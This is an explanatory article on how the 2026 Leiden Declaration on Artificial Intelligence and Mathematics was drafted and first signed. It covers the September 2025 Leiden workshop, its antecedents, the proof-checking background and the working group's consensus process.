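# How the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics was drafted and first signed

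## What the Leiden Declaration is and what preceded it

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is a public statement on how mathematicians, their institutions, governments and technology companies should deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematical research. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello and thirteen colleagues wrote it over about eight months and published it on 2 June 2026. The sixteen came from fifteen universities, according to Leiden University (2026), and all had taken part in a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, in September 2025. More than 150 professors backed the text on the first day, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. By late November 2026 the Declaration's website listed 4,445 signatories.

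The Declaration is an eleven-page document by a group that calls itself the working group. It sets out what the group values in mathematical research and how they think AI threatens it, then makes recommendations. It does not call for a ban on AI. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the world body of national mathematical communities, which awards the Fields Medal, has endorsed the text.

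### How it came about

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | The organisers send out a call for participants |
| 15–19 September 2025 | The workshop meets in Leiden; a committee forms to write a declaration |
| 28 October 2025 | Michael Harris, one of the authors, announces the drafting on a blog |
| 2 June 2026 | The working group publishes the Declaration |

In the May call, *Workshop*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2025) invited readers of a discrete mathematics mailing list to discuss how formalized mathematics and AI for theorem proving might change research. *Workshop "Mechanization and mathematical research"* (Breman, 2025), a participant's report for a Dutch mathematical journal, described the committee as an outcome of the final breakout session. The October date is based on Harris's later account (2026) in Silicon Reckoner, Harris's blog, where the announcement had appeared.

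The discussions that led to the workshop predated the call. A 2022 symposium in Toronto honoured Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist and one of the workshop's five organisers, who had asked for it to address the automation of mathematics. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University who later became another of the organisers, spoke there in response to an essay by Venkatesh. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, Ochigame said that only a handful of places could have hosted the meeting the organisers wanted, which would bring mathematicians together with historians, philosophers and policymakers.

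The Lorentz Center, the organisers' first choice, is a workshop centre at Leiden University. Its *How to organize a workshop* explains that researchers propose meetings at one of three deadlines a year, and the meetings take place 8 to 15 months later. If the same calendar applied then, the organisers probably submitted their proposal around September 2024. The press release for the Declaration calls the event a "NIAS-Lorentz Workshop". NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study in the Humanities and Social Sciences, runs workshops with the Lorentz Center to bring scholars in those fields together with natural scientists.

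### Proof, and the software that checks it

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from definitions and known results to the statement being proved, with each step following from what came before. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number. This argument proves the claim for all of the infinitely many pairs of even numbers, which checking a million examples could not do.

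Proof carries authority in mathematics because the reader does not have to trust the author. Anyone with enough training can check the steps, and a proof that survives this stays valid. A good proof also helps another person see why the theorem is true. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) distinguishes this function from certifying that the theorem is true. For most of history the two came together, since nobody could establish a theorem without taking other people through the reasoning. Computers can make it possible to certify a theorem without explaining it. Gamburd's example is a recent OpenAI proof of 166 pages with 616,000 lines of computer-checkable code, which no person had read in full when Gamburd wrote.

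Most proofs are much longer than the one about even numbers, and authors make mistakes. Journals therefore rely on peer review, in which an editor sends the paper to specialists, who look for errors and judge whether the result is new and important enough to publish. Peer review is slow and depends on a limited number of specialists. Journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

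A proof assistant is software that does part of the checking. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of a logical system. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization. The organisers name the proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Mathematicians share formalized results in libraries, such as Mathlib for Lean, so that others can reuse basic definitions, such as that of an even number.

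The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defined "even" so loosely that every whole number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that all sums of even numbers are even, but the theorem would be worthless. The working group says that errors in this translation between human and computer-encoded concepts can go unnoticed even in formalized work.

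Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work differently. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose on almost any topic in minutes, but prediction alone does not guarantee that the steps are valid, and a wrong proof may look just like a right one. A model can also write its proof in Lean, so that the kernel catches invalid steps.

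In the Declaration's preamble, the working group uses "AI" for both neural networks, such as language models, and symbolic methods, which follow explicit logical rules as Lean does. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' article about the workshop, uses the word in the same way.

### What AI could do in September 2025

When the workshop met, the best-known achievements of AI in mathematics were in competitions. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve hard problems with known solutions. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, and the organisers described such systems as performing at medal level. AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries many things and adjusts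 itself according to rewards. It writes its proofs in Lean, which can check them automatically, so it can train on a vast number of problems without a person marking the answers. At the workshop's closing symposium, Thomas Hubert of Google DeepMind explained that the same learning technique lay behind AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and Go. A peer-reviewed paper on AlphaProof's methods came out more than a year after the announcement.

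Research was different, since nobody knows beforehand whether an open problem has a solution within reach, and here AI was mostly a helper. Commelin and colleagues wrote that language models were "beginning to serve as mathematical research assistants", and cited a case study in which Adil Salim worked through a problem in convex analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro. Breman also mentioned programs that helped to generate conjectures. In the week after the Leiden workshop, Charton, de Gier and colleagues (*MATRIX-MFO Tandem Workshop*, 2025) brought researchers together at Oberwolfach in Germany for a workshop on similar uses, including machine learning as an aid on challenging problems and deep learning for automated theorem proving. AI was also already producing a good deal of bad work. When Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described to the Leiden participants a dystopian future in which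 machines prove the Riemann hypothesis on their own, journal editors replied that they were already flooded with purported proofs of it written with the help of language models.

That picture went out of date quickly. In May 2026, a few weeks before the Declaration appeared, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The working group dates its description of the technology to that month. Since then, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) has listed two problems about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as well as the Riemann hypothesis, among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) adds the stronger Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The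 people who began the Declaration in September 2025 had seen none of this. Commelin and colleagues wrote that they did not know if or when AI would surpass humans even at well-defined tasks such as producing formal proofs.

### Declarations in science

A scientific declaration publicly states how researchers think their field, or those who deal with it, should behave. It has no legal force. Signatures show that people other than the drafters share the view, and any practical effect comes later, if journals, universities, funders or governments adopt the recommendations as rules. The organisers proposed a document of this kind, a statement of ethical principles that would be neither binding nor exhaustive and that professional societies would ideally keep up to date. The Leiden working group similarly invited professional organisations to endorse its text and add their own provisions. Individuals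 can sign on the website, where their identity is confirmed by an ORCID identifier, a personal number that many researchers use to keep their publications together.

The organisers cited the Asilomar conference of February 1975 as a comparison. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The year before, some leading researchers had called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments because nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms might be. The participants concluded that most of the work could go ahead with safety measures matched to the estimated risk, but that researchers should put off the most hazardous experiments. These conclusions were not binding, but within about a year and a half, in 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along the same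 lines, which laboratories had to follow if they received its grants.

The Declaration's preamble places it alongside other texts, including the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists. Four researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden published that code in 1984, amid widespread worry about nuclear weapons. They asked scientists to consider the consequences of their research and to avoid work aimed at war or oppression, or likely to cause serious ecological damage. Scientists who judged that their own work broke the code were to stop and publicly explain why. No funder or regulator backed the code, so it could take effect only through individual decisions, which makes its influence hard to trace. The Leiden working group makes a very similar request, asking mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work".

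The Declaration's layout is closer to that of the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which also has separate recommendations for each of its audiences, in its case funders, institutions, publishers and researchers. A group of journal editors and publishers began DORA at a cell biology meeting in San Francisco in December 2012 and published it the following year. Universities and funders had been judging researchers by the impact factor of the journals they published in, which is an average of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. DORA asked them to judge the research itself instead. Organisations can sign as well as individuals, and there are now more than 20,000 signatures. DORA has had its effect where funders or employers changed their own procedures, which signing does not force them to do. The Dutch Research Council, for instance, signed in 2019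 and has since told applicants to leave impact factors out of their proposals.

Scientific American reported that the drafters modelled their statement on documents about open science and data management. Among those they refer to are UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which member states adopted in 2021, and the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Both address the scientific community and the public bodies that fund it. The Leiden working group also wanted to reach AI companies, but it conceded that mathematicians have "no comparable role" in corporate decisions to the one they have in universities and public policy.

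## The September 2025 workshop, from its own documents

Five researchers organised the workshop. Three are mathematicians: Johan Commelin of Utrecht University, Lenny Taelman of the University of Amsterdam and Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Mateja Jamnik is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and Rodrigo Ochigame is an anthropologist and historian of science and technology. Commelin also directs the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Lean library Mathlib.

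Most public information about the week comes from these five organisers. They wrote the call for participants and, in March 2026, the article about the workshop. Ochigame also gave the Lorentz Center an interview in February 2026. Breman attended but was not an organiser, so Breman's report in the Dutch journal is a useful check on what they wrote. Neither Breman nor the organisers provide minutes of the breakout sessions where participants discussed a declaration. In Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, Jim Portegies, the Declaration's convener, traced the idea to an earlier conversation in a Cambridge pub, which neither Breman nor the organisers mention.

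### The 2022 symposium in Toronto

Since 2012 the Fields Institute in Toronto has held symposia on the work of individual Fields medallists. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, when Venkatesh's turn came he said "we have enough math talks" and suggested that the participants think about how technology affects mathematics. The symposium took place from 17 to 19 October 2022. The Fields Institute's *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022) gives its theme as "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research".

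At least three of the later organisers (Venkatesh, Ochigame and Commelin) took part, as did Michael Harris of Columbia University, who published nine participants' impressions in Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022). About half of the speakers and participants joined by video. Harris considered the informal discussion between lectures the highlight, and Venkatesh described the event as a three-day conversation that continued through tea breaks and meals.

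Ochigame's talk drew on the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between Cartesian and Leibnizian standards of proof. A proof meets the Cartesian standard if a person can take in the whole argument and see why the result is true. It meets the Leibnizian standard if every step is explicit enough to check mechanically. According to Harris's summary, Ochigame argued that as mathematics has become more complex, the Cartesian standard has become less strict and the Leibnizian one stricter. Proof assistants apply the Leibnizian standard about as strictly as possible, but they don't by themselves help a proof meet the Cartesian one.

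The American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin* followed the symposium with a special issue on the same questions, to which Ochigame contributed. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (Ochigame 2023) extends the discussion from standards of proof to who does the work of mathematics and who gets credit for it. Ochigame later told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that mathematicians credit whoever proves a theorem first, so if raw computational power decides who that is, university departments will find it hard to compete with technology companies and military agencies.

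Some of what the organisers wrote in 2026 was already in the Toronto reactions. Commelin wrote in 2022 that mathematicians could help shape technology and did not have to wait to see what Silicon Valley would do. In their 2026 article, the organisers wrote that the future of mathematics "need not be something that happens to us". Venkatesh had similarly argued in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that machine reasoning would change what mathematics is, and that mathematicians and society "must" renegotiate it. The organisers' main message therefore predates the Leiden discussions, which may well have strengthened it.

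### Who took part

When the organisers advertised the workshop in May 2025, they already had 23 confirmed participants. Nearly all worked at universities, in mathematics, computer science, philosophy or history. Two worked for AI companies, Thomas Hubert at Google DeepMind and Albert Jiang at Mistral AI. The organisers offered 25 to 30 further places by application, with a deadline of 9 June, a little over two weeks later. They especially encouraged junior mathematicians to apply and had limited financial support for them.

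Together with the organisers, this would make 53 to 58 people. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* (2026) reports around sixty researchers from ten countries, so the organisers seem to have filled the places. They do not say how many people applied or how they chose among them. The list also grew after May to include Ursula Martin, who led a panel, and Harris, who gave a lecture. Both later became authors of the Declaration.

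The organisers wanted a broader mix of participants than is usual at a mathematics meeting. The Lorentz Center's announcement, *Mechanization and Mathematical Research* (2025), said that engineers, social scientists and policymakers would also attend, and contrasted the workshop with "a strictly technical conference". There may have been few policymakers. The Lorentz Center mentioned them again after the Declaration appeared, but the working group refers only to participants with experience in government, one of whom was Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister.

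Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the 23 confirmed participants, recalled in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that there was "a surprising preponderance of algebraic geometers" among the mathematicians. Quite a few people active on the Lean community's chat also took part, according to Taelman, whom Somo S. (2025) quotes in *Discussion*, a thread on that chat. The group was probably not typical of mathematicians. People who apply to spend a week discussing automation presumably care about it, whereas the working group lists indifference among researchers' common reactions to AI.

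### Post-it notes and breakout rooms

The organisers set aside a lot of time for discussion and let participants suggest what to discuss. Participants wrote questions on post-it notes, which the organisers grouped into topics. Each topic got a breakout room that day, and according to Breman, participants chose the room that interested them. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center that none of the organisers had run an academic event this way before, and that they were apprehensive at first but surprised by how well it worked.

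On the second day the breakout rooms discussed proof. The next day's topics included intuition, teaching, and inclusion and safety in the community on Zulip, a chat platform popular with Lean users. Another topic, titled "protein shakes", was whether mathematics is hard. Participants had much more influence than they would have had under a fixed programme, although the organisers still decided which questions belonged together. The published accounts include neither the notes nor what people said in the rooms, so readers cannot tell from them how often anyone raised the idea of a declaration before Friday, or who opposed it.

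The lectures and panels are easier to reconstruct, mainly from Breman's report:

| Day | Lectures and panels |
|---|---|
| Monday | Emily Riehl on proof assistants; Michael Barany on the political, economic and physical side of mathematical practice; Jiang on AI for theorem proving |
| Tuesday | Walter Dean on computational complexity; Kevin Buzzard on formalization; Catarina Dutilh Novaes on proof as dialogue; a panel on whether mechanization is changing the idea of proof; Fabian Gloeckle on search methods for theorem provers |
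| Wednesday | Heather Macbeth on how mathematicians have valued computation; Simon DeDeo on causes in mathematics; Robert Lewis on formal mathematics as a subdiscipline; a panel on what mathematicians do; Jeremy Avigad on whether mathematics is obsolete |
| Thursday | Talia Ringer on how proof assistants connect people and fields; Andreas Stylianides on education; Massimiliano Gubinelli on human stories in mathematics; a panel on why people do mathematics; Harris on whether mathematics is obsolete |
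| Friday | Gowers on whether mathematics will still exist in 2035; the public symposium |

Gowers described nine possible courses for the next ten years and estimated how likely each was. He gave a low probability to an external disaster such as nuclear war. He thought a gradual takeover was much more likely. In that case, machines might dominate combinatorics, for example, while algebraic geometers stayed independent.

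### The public symposium

The organisers opened the last afternoon to members of the public who registered in time (Leiden University, *Mathematics in the age of automated proofs*, 2025), and the event filled up. Dijkgraaf, who chaired it, began by sketching futures for mathematics ranging from utopia to dystopia, including business as usual. Hubert, the historian Stephanie Dick and Venkatesh then each gave a lecture.

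Hubert, who had led the development of AlphaProof, spoke about bringing the system from the laboratory to users. He also discussed AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that discovers new algorithms, such as ones for multiplying matrices. According to Breman, Hubert called very large-scale reinforcement learning a proven recipe for superintelligence. That claim went far beyond what AlphaProof's results at the time could support, since competition problems are a narrow test of intelligence, but it helps explain why an AI company would invest in mathematics.

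Dick, of Simon Fraser University in Vancouver, compared early ideas of what computers could do for mathematics. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theory Machine, a theorem-proving program developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the military. Dick connected the program's abstract approach with RAND planners' uncertainty about future geographical, political and military conditions. The philosopher Hao Wang, by contrast, thought that computers should be part of messy reality. Dick thought that the occupation of mathematician had changed over the centuries and was likely to change again, but would probably continue to exist.

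Venkatesh began with a letter from a student who asked, "Is AI destroying the soul of what we find interesting?" In answering, Venkatesh distinguished the extrinsic value of mathematics, its usefulness to other sciences, from two intrinsic values: it gives people an exact language for thinking and communicating, and it is a form of play. An AI that proved theorems could be just as useful to physics or biology as a human mathematician, but it could not do people's thinking or playing for them.

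Dijkgraaf closed the panel discussion by asking for a positive message. Venkatesh replied that mathematics is an essential part of being human, and Dick agreed, adding that AI might let mathematics return to older philosophical questions. Hubert endorsed both views. A leading DeepMind researcher and a workshop organiser thus agreed in public on the value of human mathematics, which suggests that the main disagreement lay elsewhere.

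The recordings were on YouTube by 3 October. Taelman told Lean users who were struggling to read the slides in the videos that not all speakers had shared them. By February 2026, Ochigame said, far more people had looked at the workshop's online materials than had attended.

### Tedium or craft

In their article, Commelin and colleagues describe a wide range of views on what mathematicians should want from computers. Some participants looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others felt that those parts might contain something essential to the craft.

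Once a mathematician has the main idea of a proof, working out the remaining cases and estimates often takes weeks or months. Much of this is routine, and a computer that did it could give the mathematician more time for new ideas. But working out the details is also how mathematicians discover that an idea fails or proves more than they expected, and it is a large part of how students learn. It is hard to know in advance which details will matter. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center that some participants saw vital and creative aspects of mathematics in this work, and that the workshop reached no consensus on how the value of different skills will or should change.

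The participants also disagreed about formal proofs. Some wanted them to have a greater role in research and teaching, while others, the organisers write, "defended the exact opposite". The organisers do not name anyone, but Breman's report gives an idea of the range of views. Lewis, of Brown University, argued that formal mathematics deserves recognition as a subdiscipline and praised its lively online community. Riehl gave rigour, clarity and the "gamification" of research as reasons to explain proofs to a computer, but asked how a shift to automatic formalization would affect human understanding, which she called "the real point of what we do".

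Harris was much more hostile to computing. He described mathematics as alive and an art form, and computing as frozen into zeros and ones. He also gave the participants homemade quince paste and asked whether there was still any point in making it if you could buy it in a shop. In the panel Martin led on the second day, some participants considered it a problem that mistakes sometimes spread through the journals, while others thought such mistakes could be fruitful.

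According to the organisers, these disagreements often revealed a tension between the values mathematicians profess and what they do. They trace the diversity of values to mathematics' heritage as both a humanistic and a scientific discipline, and caution against simple generalizations about what mathematicians value. The participants had just spent a week finding out how much they differed, which made a joint declaration harder to write, since any list of shared values would have to be acceptable to them.

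Ochigame, an organiser, had the impression that participants left with more nuanced views, and thought it would have been difficult for them to still believe either of the popular stories, that AI discovers mathematics by itself or that it puts mathematics departments out of business. Ochigame also reported one specific change of mind, having learned a lot at the workshop about the commercial interests behind AI models for mathematical reasoning.

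### The organisers' five proposals

The organisers' article has five themes, each with a proposal. They write "primarily from our own perspective", and they cover only some of the recommendations that Breman reports from the final breakout session. According to Breman, the session recommended distinguishing mathematicians' interests from corporate ones, emphasising open-source software, setting agendas with politicians, including the Global South and updating software licences. The organisers take up corporate interests, open-source software and licences. They say nothing specific about politicians or the Global South, although they do warn that unequal access to computing could distort competition between mathematicians.

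The organisers begin with values. They write that "means reshape ends": what a technology can do may come to determine what mathematicians consider significant. If computers are good at one kind of problem, for example, that kind may start to look important because progress on it is fast. The organisers want mathematicians to adopt new technology according to their own "epistemic and aesthetic values", not the logic of the technology or its developers' commercial interests. They report "broad agreement" on this at the workshop, which they do not claim for the other four proposals. The agreement is understandable, since the principle leaves open what the values are.

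The second theme is the practice of research. The organisers leave open whether, if computers became better than people at producing formal proofs, discovery would mean producing such a proof, formulating an important conjecture, or constructing an argument that explains something. They propose that mathematicians and their students discuss how their relationship to mathematics would change if computers took over many of the day-to-day tasks of research. This is the least concrete of the five proposals, and it has no clear point of completion.

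They are more specific about teaching. They compare AI with the handheld calculator, which made it less important to be able to do long calculations by hand. If AI can carry out precisely defined tasks, students may need to learn which tasks are worth carrying out and why. The organisers therefore want universities to review their undergraduate and graduate curricula and give more weight to posing problems, communicating ideas and criticising purported logical arguments, and they want students to have a say. Stylianides, a Cambridge specialist in mathematics education, had made a similar plea at the workshop for creativity, intuition and the construction of proofs. The organisers also raise the harder problem of examinations, since a student can use AI for routine calculations and proofs, but they don't offer a solution.

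On technology, the organisers propose building academic infrastructure with open-source code, transparent decisions and community oversight, so that mathematicians depend less on any single company. The main existing example is libraries of formal proofs, which many people, including amateurs, have contributed to. The organisers want licences and contributor norms that would stop companies from using these libraries without attribution or respect for authors' rights. They also support benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, that belong to the mathematical community. A company can make its system look impressive by reporting results on a narrow set of problems, and benchmarks with open-ended problems would make that harder.

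As director of the Mathlib Initiative, Commelin has a direct stake in how such libraries develop, but also knows better than most what they need. The organisers acknowledge that the most advanced systems for mathematical reasoning come from for-profit laboratories. The proposal's weak point is that the organisers do not say who would pay for an academic alternative. They cite open-source and open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as a sign that alternatives are emerging.

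The fifth theme, norms and governance, is the one relevant to the Declaration. The organisers' concerns here include the opaque use of mathematicians' work to train AI, the pressure of AI-generated papers on a publication system "already strained to the breaking point", and AI's energy use. They propose a "living statement of ethical principles" to help academic mathematicians and their institutions decide how to deal with AI systems and their developers. It might cover attribution and citation, disclosure of computing resources and training data, licences for preprints and proof libraries, and a code of conduct for using AI.

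The organisers said that whoever wrote the statement should consult widely, so that it would express values mathematicians share. Somebody would also have to keep revising it as new challenges arose, ideally under the leadership of professional societies, which have members and procedures and can outlast any group of volunteers. The organisers add that some participants had started on such a statement at the workshop. They do not say who or how far they had got, although two of the organisers, Jamnik and Ochigame, belonged to the working group.

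The advertised plan had not included a statement like this. In the call for participants, the organisers had promised reflection on how research might change, and in its announcement the Lorentz Center had spoken of sparking debate. The Declaration also differs from the organisers' proposal. It addresses governments and companies as well as mathematicians and their institutions. The working group did seek extensive feedback, but its text has a fixed date and describes AI as of May 2026. By late July, Gowers thought that unreliable AI proofs, the first threat listed in the Declaration, were less of a problem than at the time of the workshop, because the best language models made fewer things up and automatic formalization was improving.

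## How the text was written, in the drafters' accounts

### A conversation in Cambridge

According to Jim Portegies, the convener, the idea for the Declaration came before the workshop, from a conversation in Cambridge between Ursula Martin, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies*, he said the three were in a bar when they realised they would all be going to Leiden, and that they came up with the idea of a community document on AI. He told Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, that this happened during a conference. Cursor adds that the three decided to hold a session in Leiden and draft a document with the wider community.

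Portegies did not name the conference or give a date. The call for participants of 23 May 2025 did not yet list Martin or Harris, so if both already knew they were going, the conversation probably took place between late May and mid-September, although they may have had informal invitations earlier.

Most other accounts start in Leiden. Leiden University wrote that the idea emerged during the workshop. The Lorentz Center wrote that the initiative began there, in a news item that links to the interview where Portegies talks about the bar. Bryna Kra, one of the authors and a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, that the idea first came up in the workshop's discussion groups, apparently in one on policy. Harris's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), a column for Columbia University's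 news site, starts at the end of the workshop week, although Harris had joined the Cambridge conversation.

Portegies's account is second-hand, since he had not yet joined the project, but it is probably right. He worked for months with all three people who were there, and he had no obvious reason to make the story up, because a document that sixty people thought of together would sound better than one that three people planned in a pub. His account is also compatible with Kra's. Someone who had not been in Cambridge would have first heard of the idea in Leiden, and the three may have had in mind something much vaguer than a declaration.

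Portegies and others describe the Declaration as a bottom-up, community effort. The Cambridge conversation matters to that description because it means at least one of the workshop's five organisers, Ochigame, arrived with a joint document in mind. The three didn't necessarily impose it on the others, who were free to choose their breakout rooms and, if they went on to write the text, volunteered a great deal of time.

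### From the breakout rooms to a writing group

Portegies told the Lorentz Center that participants discussed the document in several breakout sessions. Breman's report for the Dutch journal mentions only the final one, which produced the drafting committee. Kra recalled that the groups were very mixed, with some mathematicians who use AI and others who do not. She said that at that stage they had in mind a document of two pages at most.

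It is less clear how many people took part in the writing. Harris writes that sixteen participants began a draft at the end of the week. The published text also has sixteen authors, so either nobody joined or left in more than eight months, or Harris took the number from the final list. The second seems more likely, because the Leiden Declaration's *About this website* page calls the drafters an "open working group", which suggests its membership could change.

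Portegies remembered that a large share of the workshop participants helped develop the document. The sixteen authors were only about a quarter of the participants, so if he is right, many others must have contributed without being authors. The Rényi Institute says that around 60 experts consulted regularly for eight to nine months and formulated the text. Neither Kra nor Portegies makes this claim, and the institute probably confused workshop attendance with the size of the working group.

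After the workshop, the initiators asked Portegies, who was not one of the organisers, to guide the writing. His research is partly about how people learn mathematics, and he develops software that helps students write proofs. He does not explain why they chose him. It may have helped that he had not proposed the document, since people with opposing views could then more easily accept him as neutral.

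Portegies describes his role as facilitating, the Lorentz Center calls him "one of the facilitators", and Scientific American wrote that he led the project. From his own description, he sounds more like a committee chair than a lead author. In *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* (2026), a blog post about the press coverage, Harris credits Portegies with doing more than anyone to keep the writing on track.

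Harris announced the project publicly on the blog Silicon Reckoner on 28 October 2025, less than six weeks after the workshop and seven months before publication. The post shows that drafting was under way that autumn, regardless of what the drafters later remembered. It would mainly have reached people who already followed Harris's writing on mathematics and AI, much of which is critical of the AI industry.

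### How sixteen people agreed

The group met regularly online, according to Kra. Portegies told Cursor that he tried to find as much overlap as possible between the members' viewpoints. For example, someone who uses a language model every day and someone who refuses to use one won't agree on whether mathematicians should use AI, but they may well agree that anyone who does should say so in the paper. The published text has this kind of common ground in several places. The Leiden Declaration states in its preamble that mathematicians can choose "whether and how" to adopt AI, and its first recommendation is to disclose the use of automated tools.

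Ochigame said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the group would publish only when it had reached full consensus, after gathering feedback widely and debating every point in detail. Any one of the sixteen could therefore keep a passage open, which largely explains why the work took so long. Ochigame said that the process "tested everyone's patience", and told Scientific American that no other writing process in Ochigame's experience had involved so much debate for such a short text.

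In its announcement, Leiden University quotes a more cautious statement from Ochigame, that the group reached consensus "on the main points". Kra also spoke of agreement on the most important points. This need not contradict what Ochigame told Gizmodo, since all sixteen could accept the final wording while disagreeing about some of the questions behind it.

Formal verification is an example. When the text came out, a reader of Harris's blog objected that it should have focused on the combination of AI and formal proof checking, because this would transform mathematics, including peer review. Harris replied that the authors had different opinions on that question and that "transformative" was not at all the right word. The Declaration asks mathematicians to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate" and suggests that organisations might insist on formal verification "when appropriate".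 This wording leaves open when formal verification is appropriate, so both enthusiasts and sceptics can sign it.

Kra insisted that the result was "not a compromise" and that it was much better than what any one of them would have written alone. On this account, the Declaration contains only what everyone could support, rather than things some drafters disliked but accepted in exchange for things they wanted. Leaving out whatever someone objects to normally makes a text shorter, but this one grew from a planned two pages to eleven. Kra attributes the growth to the idea developing as the group kept looking for consensus, so the drafters may have come to agree on things they had not agreed on in September. The text may also have grown partly because they added qualifications and audiences until everyone was satisfied.

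Portegies said that having philosophers and historians of science in the group was very helpful, but that the diversity of perspectives also made it very hard to produce clear, unified statements on behalf of the field.

### Describing AI's effects or recommending action

Portegies told the Lorentz Center that he had at times wondered whether the group's differences of opinion were too big for it to agree on recommendations. He had also wondered whether the group should instead simply describe how mathematicians use AI, so that readers would understand the "ins and outs".

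A descriptive document would have been easier to agree on, because the drafters would have needed only a common view of what AI systems can do and how they affect journals, careers and research. To make recommendations, they also had to agree on what people should do in response. A mathematician who thinks that language models often fail to cite their sources might conclude that authors should search the literature more carefully, that companies should change their products, or that credit for individual results matters less than it used to.

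A description of AI in 2026 would have gone out of date quickly. Recommendations such as disclosing one's tools still apply when the tools improve. They also give journals, funders and governments something to adopt, as happened with DORA.

The drafters mainly cite urgency. Portegies said that they felt they had to make a statement as a field, and that they found a lot of common ground in the end. Kra's interview with the Rényi Institute helps explain the urgency. She said that many of the people with strong public opinions about the future of mathematics are not mathematicians and mostly represent companies with an interest in the matter, while mathematicians are not loud and sometimes cannot make themselves heard. If that was the problem, a neutral description would have done little to solve it.

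Harris confirmed on the day of publication that scope was a major issue, writing that the process had taken somewhat longer than anticipated while the authors discussed different options at length. Harris does not list the options, and a purely descriptive text may have been only one of them. Another question was how far to go beyond research. Kra said that the group had also discussed education and scientific publishing. In its preamble, the Leiden Declaration adopts the perspective of mathematical research but says that much of the text applies equally to these other areas.

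None of the drafters says who favoured which option, or whether anyone left the group over it. Portegies says he thought of a descriptive document when agreement seemed out of reach. These accounts therefore don't establish that there were two camps, one for describing and one for recommending.

In the end the group leaned heavily toward recommendations. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* makes 23, grouped by audience: eleven for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and funders, and four for policymakers. A further section covers commercial AI. What remains of the descriptive part is mostly in the list of threats.

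Not everyone who had been in Leiden shared the consensus among the sixteen authors. Gowers, who had spoken at the workshop, did not sign because the text makes "confident assertions and recommendations" in several places where he felt somewhat uncertain. He agreed with almost all of the recommendations for individuals and was very glad that the Declaration existed. A descriptive text would have removed some of his objections, though perhaps not all, since they also concerned some of the values and threats.

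"Did we get everything right? Of course not!" Kra said, adding that people need not agree on every point. She counted it as a success that readers were taking the text back to their departments to discuss what to do. Michael Barany, a historian of mathematics who helped write the Declaration, gave a related reason for taking part. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he said that mathematicians' conversations about their values and institutions can affect the field as much as their conversations about theories. If so, the Declaration could be useful even to people who reject some of its recommendations. But the drafters spent eight months working on the exact wording, which suggests that they wanted to do more than start a discussion.

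### Who read the drafts

Portegies said that the document went through several versions and that the group got extensive feedback from the mathematics community. On the Declaration's website, the authors thank the "many members of the mathematical community" who commented on "an early draft". The singular "draft" suggests that they circulated only one version widely.

The authors do not name the commenters or say how they chose them. The best evidence about readers outside the group comes from the International Mathematical Union (IMU). Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote in *IMU News 137* (2026) that the IMU's executive committee and its committee on publishing had closely followed the development of the text. He also wrote that some of the reactions "we have seen" already showed why the Declaration was useful, since they prompted discussion of what mathematicians want to protect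 and what they are willing to change.

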